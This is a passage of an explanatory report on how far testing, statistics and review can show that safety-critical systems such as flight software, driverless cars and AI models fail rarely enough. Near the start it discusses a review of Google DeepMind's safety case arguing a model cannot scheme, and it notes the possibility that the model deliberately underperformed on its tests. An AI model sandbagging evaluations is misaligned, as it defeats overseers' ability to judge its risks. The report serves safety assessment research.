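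They also dispute the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything. If an AI model with broad access could cause similar damage by mistake, even perfect evidence that it cannot scheme would not rule that damage out. The example is more relevant to the safety case's headline claim, which covers all severe harm from a misaligned model, than to its detailed argument, which covers only scheming.

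Google DeepMind clarified the intended claim before the review and could comment on a draft. It had already listed several of the same weaknesses in its safety case, including tests that may be too specific, few and noisy human comparisons, and the possibility that the model underperformed on purpose, but held that the argument would still stand in the near future. Barrett and colleagues reply that Google DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They add that such gaps are typical of the field, and that they could find the gaps only because Google DeepMind had published its argument and tests.

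## Failure rates too small to show by testing alone

Some failure-rate limits are so low that nobody could run enough tests to support them, even with a perfect scorer and test conditions that match use exactly. The best-known example is in civil aviation, where a critical computer system must cause fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this limit is less excessive than it sounds. If one critical system on each of 1,000 aircraft just met the limit, the fleet would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

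### Three billion tests

By the zero-failure rule, a limit of 10^-9 requires about 3 × 10^9 tests without a failure for 95% confidence. The time this takes depends on what counts as one test:

| One test | Time for three billion tests |
|---|---|
| A software run of 0.1 seconds | 9.5 years on one computer |
| An approach to a stop sign, one every five miles | 68,000 years for one car at 25 miles an hour |
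| An hour of flight | 342,000 years for one aircraft |

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait falls to 114 years. Demonstrating at 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement would take three times as long, with no failures.

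Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, they will wait an average of 1.3 years for a failure. But a flight-control computer handles at least ten inputs a second, so testing it at the same speed takes at least as long as real operation.

Even if a program keeps improving steadily as developers repair its faults, testing may take far too long to find enough of them. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data in an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the ten-hour requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear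 first, so the remaining ones get harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

They also give a simple rule for an assessor who has no relevant evidence before the test. If a system has run for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t ÷ (t + s). This probability is 50% when s equals t, so a 50% chance of another billion failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, unless the assessor had strong grounds for confidence beforehand.

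### What driverless fleets have shown by 2026

Road deaths are rare enough to cause the same problem. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers, whose rate is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Strigini notes in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

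The robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. Its total had been just over 220 million at the end of March, according to Waymo (2026), so at about 50 million miles a quarter it would have passed 275 million in July. The table shows what the miles up to June can support. The crash counts follow from the percentages that Waymo publishes, and all rates are per million miles:

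| Crashes | Human rate | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate, 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | about 183 | 0.76 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | about 3 | 0.029 |
| Death | about 0.011 | between 0 and 3 | between 0.011 and 0.029 |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo adjusted the human injury rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, still more than three times the upper bound for Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

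The miles driven so far do not yet show that Waymo's cars kill less often than human drivers. Waymo's summary combines deaths with serious injuries, so the number of fatal crashes could be anywhere from zero to three. If there were none, the upper bound is 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate of 1.09. If there was one, the upper bound is 1.75, and the fleet would need to drive 435 million miles in total, without another fatal crash, to bring it down to the human rate. If there were three, it would need 711 million. The human rate is also a national average, while Waymo's cars had driven only in certain cities. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the cars' restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limitation of the data.

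The calculation treats all these miles as tests of the same car. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that a constant failure rate requires an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions, whereas manufacturers update their software and move into new cities. If only the latest quarter's 50 million miles counted, and no one died in them, the upper bound would still be 6 deaths per 100 million miles, over five times the human rate. Some developers aim for cars 100 times as safe as human drivers, or about one death in 10 billion miles. To demonstrate that, Waymo's fleet would have to drive without a death for 150 years at its 2026 pace.

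All this evidence also came from public roads, so a developer who has to justify the first million miles needs another approach. Waymo presents the evidence as a retrospective check and relies on a separate safety case to decide whether its cars are ready.

### Asking less of the component

Engineers can design a system so that no single component has to meet the strictest limit. Suppose a learned component sometimes plans a dangerous path, and a separate safety monitor stops the car when it detects one. Then

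accident rate = rate of dangerous paths × share of them that the monitor misses

If the component plans one dangerous path per million miles and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of them, the car has one accident per billion miles. Testers can check the two rates separately. If they split the 5% error probability equally between the two, they need about 3.7 million miles without a dangerous path and 3,700 dangerous paths that the monitor stops, instead of three billion miles without an accident.

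The monitor can be much simpler than the component it supervises. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a subsystem that only brings the car to a safe stop might not need machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods. Strigini thinks a simple monitor might even have no systematic misses, but that this becomes less likely in a complex environment, where engineers also have to limit false alarms.

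The second factor is the most likely source of error in the calculation. The 3,700 dangerous paths must be of the kinds that the component produces, in the same proportions, but a good component produces very few. Testers who invent them may choose ones that the monitor handles easily. Retraining the component can also change which dangerous paths it plans, so an unchanged monitor may start to miss more of them.

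A vote over several images can reduce the demand on a network in a similar way. In Pai's airport example, the camera system examines 12 images of each no-entry sign and reports the sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network missed each image independently with a probability of 0.1, the probability of failure would be

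sum for i = 7 to 12 of (12 choose i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(12−i) ≈ 0.00005

This is a quarter of the limit of 0.0002, so a network that misses one image in ten could satisfy a requirement of one failure in 5,000.

Pai acknowledges that images from one approach are not independent, but still defends the result as a way of setting requirements, arguing that random misses lie between the best and the worst possible behaviour. That defence fails if misses cluster on particular signs. Suppose 1% of signs are so faded that the network misses them in every image, and it misses the rest in 9% of images. Its average miss rate is 9.9%, which meets the requirement, but the system fails on at least 1% of signs, 50 times the limit. Pai also requires tests of the finished component on realistic, dependent images. Those tests would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure to support the limit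 of 0.0002 directly, so the vote may make the system safer without shortening the final test.

### Channels that fail together

Redundancy promises a larger gain. An aircraft might run three programs that separate teams wrote for the same task, and act on the majority's answer. If each program fails on a given input with probability p, and the failures are independent, then at least two fail with probability

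3p² − 2p³

Suppose a system runs three programs and fails when at least two of them fail on the same run. If each program fails independently with probability p = 10^-6 per run, the system fails with probability about 3 × 10^-12 per run. Butler and Finelli calculate that at one run per second, the probability of system failure in an hour would be about 10^-8. Without independence, that hourly probability could be anywhere from 0 to about 1%.

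Experiments have contradicted the assumption that versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson commissioned 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but failed together much more often than independence would predict.

Separate teams can make the same mistake, but versions would fail together even if the teams had nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Strigini explain that when one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, which makes it more likely that the other version fails too. If d is the probability that a version fails on a particular input, then for two versions developed in the same way,

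probability that both fail = (average of d)² + variance of d

Suppose each version fails on 10% of the hardest 1% of inputs and never on the rest, so each has a failure rate of 0.001. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail together on one input in a million. If their failures are independent only within the hardest 1%, the joint rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as high. Heavy fog makes signs hard for both a camera and a laser scanner, even though these differ more than two programs do.

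Testing cannot easily establish that joint failures are rare enough. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and independence suggests a joint failure about once in several billion hours. If the versions actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a single system would have a 92% chance of running for 100 years without a joint failure. Someone who took 100 years without a joint failure as proof of independence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of several hundred. Testers who do not assume independence again need three billion tests to support a limit of 10^-9 on joint failures.

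### Proof for most inputs and tests for the rest

Ray and Thakkar's combination of proof and sampling can bring even a limit of one in a billion within reach. If failures can occur only in the region that the proof does not cover, then

total failure rate = weight of the unproved region × failure rate inside it

The weight is the probability that an input in use falls in the region. For a region of weight w and a limit L, testers need about 3w/L tests inside the region without a failure. With a limit of 10^-9, the numbers are:

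| Weight of the unproved region | Tests needed inside it |
|---|---|
| 1 (nothing proved) | 3,000,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 3,000,000 |
| 0.000001 | 3,000 |
| 0.000000001 | none |

The last row needs no tests because the total rate would meet the limit even if the program always failed in the region.

One of their examples is a small monitoring program that rarely receives large inputs. A single proof covers every input below 50, which accounts for 99.4% of use. The method samples only inputs of 50 and above, because they go through a condition that the automated prover cannot analyse. One such sample provides as much evidence as 176 samples from ordinary use, because only about one ordinary input in 176 is that large.

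The saving depends on testers being able to generate inputs inside the region directly. If they waited for inputs from a region of weight 10^-6 to turn up by chance, they would need three billion ordinary inputs to collect 3,000 useful ones. Ray and Thakkar avoid this because they know the probability distribution of every input and can restrict it to the region. For traffic, testers would need a track or simulator that produces the right scenes in the right proportions.

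An error in the weight also changes the result by the same factor. If the region's weight is 10^-5, the same 3,000 tests support only a weaker limit of 10^-8. Ray and Thakkar assume that the weight is known exactly. If engineers had to estimate it from recordings of real use, then to show that it is below 10^-6 they would need about three million independent recordings, with none from the region. That is still far fewer than three billion, and a program could check them if the region is clearly defined.

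The figure of 3,000 tests comes from a calculation, not an experiment. Ray and Thakkar tried their tool on 126 programs from a public collection of 601, having excluded those with unsupported features, no variable inputs, errors or excessive running times. The tool determined the rate exactly for 59 of the 126. Across all 126, the median margin of error was 0.3 percentage points, which is far larger than one in a billion.

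The tool cannot analyse a neural network, but a developer could apply the idea to a system that contains one by proving that most situations are safe whatever the network does. If a car's speed and an accurate map guarantee that it can't reach a junction within the next ten seconds, missing a stop sign in that time cannot cause a collision. The proof then depends on the map being accurate. Littlewood and Strigini warn more generally that a proof concerns a formal description of a system and its surroundings, so it cannot rule out a difference between that description and the real world. A proof can also contain mistakes, and discovering that a proof is wrong does not show how often the system will fail.

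### Producing rare failures in a simulator

With a simulator, testers can make rare conditions common and correct for it afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. It extends the weighting of hard cases in a test set to conditions that are too rare to collect on the road. They draw n situations from an artificial distribution that favours likely failures, and calculate

estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ n) × sum over failed runs of (probability of the situation in use ÷ probability of the situation in the simulation)

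Suppose a detector misses a stop sign only if there is glare, the sign is half hidden and the lens is wet. If each condition occurs independently on one approach in 1,000, all three coincide once in a billion approaches. In the simulator, testers give each condition a probability of one half, so all three coincide in one run in eight. Each of those runs has a weight of 10^-9 ÷ 0.125, or 8 × 10^-9. Out of 1,000 runs, about 125 fail, so the estimated failure rate is 0.125 × 8 × 10^-9 = 10^-9 per approach, with a standard error of about 8% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would take a billion runs on average to find one failure.

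That small error is misleading if the detector also fails for a reason the testers have not thought of. Suppose it misses one sign in 10,000 in ordinary conditions. Only about 125 of the 1,000 simulated runs have none of the three rare conditions, so there is about a 99% chance that this failure does not appear. The testers would then report a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate is about one in 10,000.

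A valid upper bound would reveal the problem. The ordinary runs have a weight of about 8, because the simulation makes them eight times rarer than they are in use. Even if none of the 1,000 runs had failed, the rule of three (3/1,000) multiplied by this largest weight would give a bound of about 2.4%. Importance sampling is therefore good at measuring how often a known kind of failure occurs, but it cannot show that there are no other kinds. Ray and Thakkar similarly criticize many methods in the field for reporting a single estimate or an interval that is valid only for very large samples. They would accept an importance-sampling estimate only with a bound that holds for the actual number of runs, which they can calculate if the weights have a known maximum.

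Multilevel splitting reaches rare failures in stages. Testers might first simulate many approaches and keep those in which the detector has not found the sign by 60 metres. They continue these with new random variations, keep those in which it still has not found the sign by 50 metres, and so on. If they keep one run in ten at each of nine stages, the estimated failure rate is 0.1^9, or one in a billion. Each stage needs only enough runs to measure a probability of one in ten.

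Both techniques rely on the simulator to reproduce the causes of failure and on the testers to know how often those causes occur. In the stop-sign example, the estimate depends on the assumption that the three conditions are independent. But low sun after a shower produces both glare and a wet lens. If the combination is 100 times as common as independence suggests, the failure is also 100 times as common as estimated, and more simulated runs would not correct the error.

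### Extrapolating from near misses

A test without failures may still contain near misses. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so testers can calculate how likely a prompt is to produce a particular harmful sentence even if the model never writes it. Anthropic's *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses these probabilities to predict how a model will behave when it receives far more prompts than testers can try. The highest probability among the prompts rose predictably as the number of prompts grew, which made it possible to forecast behaviour such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of prompts.

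In a simplified example with invented numbers, testers send 1,000 prompts and calculate the probability of a harmful answer for each. The tenth-highest probability is 10^-8 and the highest is 10^-6. Between the top 1% of prompts and the top 0.1%, the exponent (ignoring its minus sign) falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it will be 4.5 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, 3.4 for the worst of 100,000 and 2.5 for the worst of a million. The worst of a million prompts would then have about a 0.3% chance of producing a harmful answer, compared with one in a million for the worst of the original 1,000.

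Small errors grow quickly in such a forecast. If the highest probability in the test had been 10^-6.4, each step would reduce the exponent by a fifth, and the forecast for a million prompts would be 0.05%, less than a fifth of the original figure. A single prompt can make that difference, so testers should fit the trend to many of the highest values and report how much the forecast varies when they leave some out.

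More prompts would reduce this kind of error, but they would not show that the trend continues beyond the test. The worst prompt in a million may work in a way that none of the first 1,000 did, such as through a newly discovered jailbreak. The forecast also applies only to prompts of the kind tested and to the harmful answers whose probability the testers calculated. Butler and Finelli raise the same objection to every statistical model of very rare software failures. Experiments can show that such a model is accurate where failures are common enough to count, but it may still be wrong about failure rates of one in a billion. Checking it at that level would take the billions of tests it was meant to replace.

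## Combining tests with earlier evidence and remaining doubt

Developers usually know something about a component before its final test. An earlier version may have driven millions of miles, or engineers may have verified a simple monitor that stops the car after most errors. The zero-failure rule does not use this evidence, but conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor include it without assuming more than it supports.

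### The least confidence that fits the evidence

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, with a probability for every range of failure rates, and few assessors could defend one. In the conservative version, the assessor makes a single statement: before the tests, they have confidence a that the failure rate is at most some low value e. Infinitely many priors agree with that statement. The method looks for the one that, after n tests without a failure, gives the least confidence that the failure rate is within the limit b:

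1. It puts all of the probability a exactly at e. Of all the rates up to e, this is the one at which the component is least likely to pass.
2. It puts the remaining 1 − a just above b, where the component is over the limit but as likely as possible to pass.
3. It puts nothing between e and b, because a component there would meet the limit.

Bayes' theorem then gives

least confidence = a(1 − e)^n ÷ [a(1 − e)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n]

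Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a stop-sign detector misses at most one sign in 10,000, and has to show that it misses at most one in 1,000. A detector that misses one in 10,000 has a 0.920 probability of passing 830 approaches in a row, and one that misses one in 1,000 has a 0.436 probability. After 830 approaches without a miss, the assessor's confidence that the detector meets the required limit is at least 0.9 × 0.920 ÷ (0.9 × 0.920 + 0.1 × 0.436), or 95%. Without prior evidence, reaching 95% confidence in the same limit takes 2,995 approaches without a miss.

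The number of tests depends heavily on a:

| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 0.0001 | Tests without a failure for 95% confidence in 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The method requires more tests than the zero-failure rule if a is below about 56% or if the limit is close to e. For a limit of 0.00011, the assessor with 90% prior confidence needs about 74,700 tests, compared with 27,200 under the zero-failure rule. No number of tests can support a limit below e, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in any rate lower than e.

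### Driverless cars and a single death

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars in 2019 and extended it in 2020. In their example, a company aims for cars 100 times as safe as human drivers, and an assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the cars meet this goal. The fleet then needs to drive 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show with 95% confidence that the cars kill no more often than human drivers. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the fleet needs 476 million miles.

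By Zhao and colleagues' formulas, a fleet with one death needs about 1.56 billion miles in total to support the same claim, compared with 435 million under the ordinary calculation. They assume that no car can do better than one death in 10^15 miles, and after a death, the worst case is that all the good cars have that rate. The death is then strong evidence that the car is unsafe, just as a single miss was strong evidence against the safety monitor.

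Waymo's 271.3 million miles may include up to three fatal crashes. With none, an assessor with the 90% prior could be at least 99.4% confident that the cars have fatal crashes no more often than human drivers, but with one, the guaranteed confidence would drop to about 0.002%. The assessor can avoid so large a drop by stating and justifying more detailed beliefs, such as how likely good cars are to be merely good rather than almost perfect.

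An assessor also has to choose the worst case for the question at hand. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior that is the worst case for one question can be too optimistic for another. In the stop-sign example, suppose the detector has passed only 100 approaches and the question is its expected failure rate. The prior that gives the least confidence in the limit gives an expected rate of 0.018%, but other priors that fit the same belief give rates as high as 0.049%.

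### A prior that does most of the work

The main objection is that a is a judgment, and it can determine the conclusion on its own. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.0001 needs no tests to claim 95% confidence that it is at most 0.001. Even the 90% in the example is a strong belief. An assessor relying only on tests would need 23,025 passes to reach 90% confidence in a failure rate of at most 0.0001. Starting from that belief saves about 2,200 tests, but the assessor has to assume something that would take about ten times as many tests to show.

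Zhao and colleagues suggest basing such a belief on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to be free of safety faults. This is most plausible for a simple safe-stop subsystem. A neural network that recognises signs has no comparable track record of verification, and good scores on internal test data are weak evidence about rates as low as 0.0001.

An assessor can respond to the objection with sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with other values. In the example, changing e matters less than changing a. With a at 90%, raising e from zero to 0.0005 increases the required number of tests only from 747 to 1,494. But if a should have been only 70%, then 830 passes support 83% confidence, not 95%. A more useful approach is to report the lowest prior confidence that still supports the 95% claim. That minimum is 90% after 830 passes and 56% after 2,995,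 so a reader who rejects the first figure may still accept the second.

The other reply is that the worst-case prior at least adds no assumptions to what the assessor stated. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, from November 2025, shows how much difference such assumptions can make. Under Littlewood and Wright's prior, in which every failure rate is equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure give a 99% chance of getting through the next 46 without one. The paper then keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the worst prior that fits those probabilities, the same claim requires 46,861 demands without a failure. The roughly tenfold difference comes from the detailed shape of the uniform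 prior, which nobody had justified.

The paper also shows how a vague statement can make a claim impossible to establish. If the boundary at one in 10,000 moves above about one in 4,600, no amount of success after a single failure is enough. The paper acknowledges in its conclusion that even partial priors strongly influence the result when failure rates are very low. Worst-case priors therefore protect against assumptions the assessor did not notice making, but not against a stated belief that is wrong.

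### Evidence from an earlier version

Developers often have a long record for the previous version and a short one for the new version. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor also state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. If this confidence is 100%, every mile of the old version counts for the new one. If it is 99% and the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, the new one still needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80% confidence, it needs over 170 million. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

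Applied to the stop-sign detector, their formula has a surprising consequence. The assessor is 90% confident that version 7 misses at most one sign in 10,000, and 90% confident that version 8 is no worse. For 95% confidence that version 8 is within the limit of one in 1,000:

| Approaches passed by version 7 | Approaches version 8 must pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,730 |
| 830 | about 1,450 |
| 2,300 | about 1,320 |
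| 10,000 | about 2,070 |

Version 7's successes strengthen the case for version 8 only up to a point. After that, more successes weaken it, because a very long clean record suggests that version 7 is almost perfect. The assessor's 10% doubt includes the possibility that an almost perfect version 7 was followed by a version 8 just over the limit, and the long record makes this possibility more likely than the others. Zhao and colleagues call such a record "too good to be true".

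All four numbers are also higher than 830, the number for a component assessed alone with a 90% prior. An assessor with direct grounds for 90% confidence in version 8 should use those grounds, because they are stronger than the belief that version 8 is no worse than version 7.

That belief needs its own evidence, and a trend of improvement is not enough. Zhao and colleagues note that reliability can grow over many updates even though some updates made the system worse, and that the latest update is the one that matters. They also reject measuring safety by the fall in how often safety drivers take over from test cars, because drivers who come to trust a car may intervene less often even when they should.

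Srivastava handles updates without probabilities. In R-BED, each piece of evidence comes with a list of the parts of the system it depends on. A major change to a part on which the evidence depends critically makes that evidence invalid, while a minor change requires a retest. Evidence that depends only peripherally on the changed part stays valid and needs a review at most. If nobody declared the dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest. Under these rules, a detector's old test results are no longer valid after it has been thoroughly retrained. This is stricter than Zhao and colleagues' calculation, but nobody has to estimate how likely it is that the new version is worse. Srivastava admits that the rules do not yet cover cases where many small patches add up to a large change.

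### When results may not be independent

The formula for the least confidence assumes independent tests, as the zero-failure rule does. Testers can choose larger units, such as drives, but they can seldom be certain that nothing links them. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include that uncertainty in the prior. They use a model with two unknowns, the failure rate x and the probability λ that one failure follows another. The chance of n passes in a row is

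(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x ÷ (1 − x))^(n−1)

If λ equals x, the results are independent and the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − x)^n. The larger λ is, the more the results cluster. A detector that misses one sign in 1,000 passes 2,995 independent approaches 5% of the time. If λ is one half, it passes them 22% of the time. If λ is 1, every result repeats the first, and the detector passes 99.9% of the time however many approaches there are.

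*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) combines this model with the single belief about e. The table applies the result to the detector, starting from 90% confidence that its failure rate is at most 0.0001. In the two right-hand columns, the assessor also allows a 1% chance that the test results are positively correlated. In the last column, the 90% confidence is instead that the detector never fails.

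| Tests passed | Certainly independent | 1% doubt about independence | 1% doubt, component may be perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 830 | 95.0% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 4,500 | 99.8% | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| 20,000 | nearly 100% | 92% | 98.9% |
| 50,000 | nearly 100% | 38% | 98.9% |

With a small doubt about independence, confidence rises to about 98% and then falls. A component with a failure rate of exactly 0.0001 has less than a 1% chance of passing 50,000 independent tests. A worse component whose results all repeat the first has a 99.9% chance, so the longer the run of passes, the more it favours the second explanation. The fall to 38% comes partly from how little the assessor said about good components. If they had also justified some confidence in rates far below 0.0001, it would start much later. Only the possibility of perfection prevents it altogether, and then confidence levels off at

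a ÷ (a + (1 − b) × probability of positive correlation)

Salako and Zhao consider perfection possible for a simple reactor protection system but not for driving software that relies on machine learning.

Even slight doubt about whether test results are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on the probability of failure. In one example, 100,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound of 0.000047 at 99% confidence if the results are independent. A probability of only 0.35% that they are positively correlated raises the bound to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high. A possible negative correlation, in which failures and successes alternate more often than they would by chance, has no noticeable effect on the bound as long as no test fails.

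A few failures can strengthen the evidence from testing. If every result repeated the first, the record would contain only passes or only failures, so a record with both rules out that explanation. Confidence can then approach certainty as passes accumulate, although each failure also raises the number of passes required. In practice, a test that has never recorded a failure in any version of the component deserves more suspicion than one that has.

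### Doubt about the tests themselves

Salako and Zhao give two examples of what could produce a long run of passes from a bad component: the tests may all be easy, or the scorer may overlook failures. Both are faults in the testing, and repeating the same tests cannot expose them. For an assessor who allows for such faults,

total doubt ≤ doubt that would remain if the tests were sound + chance that they were not sound

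If each term is 5%, the assessor can claim only 90% confidence. More passes reduce the statistical term but leave the other where it was. For a limit of 0.001 and 95% confidence overall, the required number of passes rises as follows:

| Chance that the tests were not sound | Left for chance in sampling | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 2,995 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,505 |
| 4% | 1% | 4,603 |
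| 4.9% | 0.1% | 6,905 |
| 5% | 0% | no number is enough |

The table treats the statistical error probability as a degree of belief. Strictly, an analyst should calculate that term with a prior.

If there is a 5% chance that the tests are unsound, the total doubt cannot fall below 5% unless the assessor has other evidence about the component. Suppose that evidence would justify 90% confidence that the component is within the limit even if the tests were worthless. The component would then be over the limit in only a tenth of the cases where the tests are unsound, so the minimum doubt would be 0.5%. This holds only if the other evidence does not share the suspected fault, so internal tests with the same labels would not count.

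Passes can even increase the doubt about whether the scorer works, because a scorer that never reports a failure records a pass every time, whereas a sound test of a real component sometimes finds a miss. For the detector in the worst case above, with independent results, an initial 5% chance that the scorer has this fault grows to 5.7% after 830 passes and to 30% after 20,000. Only a different kind of check can reduce that chance, such as planting known failures among the results or having other people label a sample.

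### Ways to write the doubt down

A safety case can separate statistical doubt from doubt about the assumptions behind the statistics. In argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) start with a claim and its statistical confidence. They then list the reasons why the underlying assumptions could be wrong, such as insufficient coverage or personal bias, and assess these as an additional doubt, d. The original confidence and d are combined into a new confidence, using a rule that the safety case has to justify. They describe such rules as very much a research topic. In many cases, engineers will instead deal with each reason until they judge it insignificant, which leaves the confidence unchanged but gives reviewers a list of reasons to check.

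*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tries to quantify confidence in a whole safety argument, using two rules from Assurance 2.0. One adds up the doubts about all the parts of an argument, which gives a lower bound on confidence however the doubts are related. The other multiplies the confidences, which assumes they are independent. The paper applies both rules to a seven-component part of an argument that a developer could take an AI system offline within seven days of a new kind of cyberattack. With invented probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main components, multiplication gives a confidence of 20% and adding the doubts gives a lower bound of zero. For confidence in this part to reach 95%, each component would need about 99.3%.

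The same arithmetic applies to the four claims in AMLAS's verification argument. If they share a total doubt of 5% equally, each may contribute 1.25%. For a limit of 0.001, the statistical part then requires 4,380 tests instead of 2,995. Running the extra tests is feasible, but justifying 98.75% confidence that the test data represent the road is much harder.

The paper concedes that a more thorough argument gets a lower total under these rules, because each additional claim with any doubt reduces it. It proposes getting the individual probabilities from language models acting as a panel of experts. This makes the process easier to repeat, but the estimates can still be wrong in the same way each time. The paper's more convincing use of the numbers is to decide which doubts to investigate first.

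Subjective logic records doubt as a separate quantity. It splits an opinion on a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations in favour and s against, the usual formulas are

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) applies subjective logic to a detector of traffic cones at roadworks. The detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. Herd and Heinemann then add uncertainty by hand because they do not know enough about the quality of the data set. If an assessor added 0.05 and scaled the other values down, the belief would fall to 0.908 and the uncertainty would rise to 0.051. A single probability of 91% would not show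 that more than half of the remaining doubt comes from lack of knowledge rather than observed misses.

These figures are easy to misread. The belief of 0.956 is almost the same as the share of cones the detector found, and the formula doesn't include the miss rate the requirement allows. The belief would be the same whether the requirement allowed one miss in ten or one in 1,000, although the data support the claim that the detector meets the first limit and clearly contradict the claim that it meets the second. The uncertainty is tiny because the calculation treats every cone as an independent test. If the cones came from only 100 independent scenes, an uncertainty of about 0.02 would be more appropriate.

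Herd and Heinemann mainly aim to update the opinion while the system runs. In a simulation, they check ten frames at a time and count a violation whenever the detector misses at least half the cones in a frame. Frames without violations slowly increase the belief, while a violation immediately moves some of it to disbelief. They deliberately depart from Bayes' theorem so that people react quickly to a problem. The result is therefore useful as an alarm, but it is not the probability that the component meets its limit.

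### What independent review adds

A reviewer can reduce the doubt that remains however many tests are run. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the testing has a serious fault, and a reviewer would find such a fault 80% of the time. If the reviewer finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. A second, equally good reviewer would bring it down to 0.2% by looking in different places, but would add almost nothing if they relied on the same assumptions as the first. The rate at which reviewers find faults is rarely known, but an organisation could measure it by planting faults in old test reports.

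Srivastava grades evidence by who produced it. At level I0, the assessor is the team that builds or runs the system. At I1 it is a separate team under the same management, at I2 an internal function that reports elsewhere, and at I3 an outside party with no commercial stake in the outcome. Where a failure could cause severe or irreversible harm, I0 evidence alone is not enough, and the person who approves the system must not be the evaluation owner or the business owner. A safeguard counts as verified only once a party at I2 or I3 has checked the evidence that it works. Srivastava adds that independent evidence can still be wrong, because an outside laboratory that uses the developer's labels will repeat the developer's labelling errors.

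*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends appointing reviewers whose explicit goal is to find flaws, first within the team, then elsewhere in the organisation and finally outside it. It cites an external review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of inadvertent launch. One participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' lack of bias towards confirming that the system was safe. The paper leaves open whether answering an objection should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. In the calculation above, confidence rises only if the reviewer was capable of finding a real fault and found none.

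### What the automotive standards require

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as a camera failing to recognise a sign in low sun. It divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Manufacturers have to define how much remaining risk is acceptable, derive validation targets from that limit and justify both. They also have to argue that the risk from unidentified hazardous scenarios is low enough. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, adds requirements for data sets and for a structured argument that the AI component is safe. Neither document sets a universal failure rate or number of tests, so a manufacturer has to defend its own limit, confidence level and prior.

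Herd and Heinemann explain that under the American standard UL 4600, an argument is valid only if valid evidence supports every claim. Manufacturers also attach measurable indicators to claims and monitor them throughout the system's life. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim no longer holds as stated, however many tests the component passed before release.
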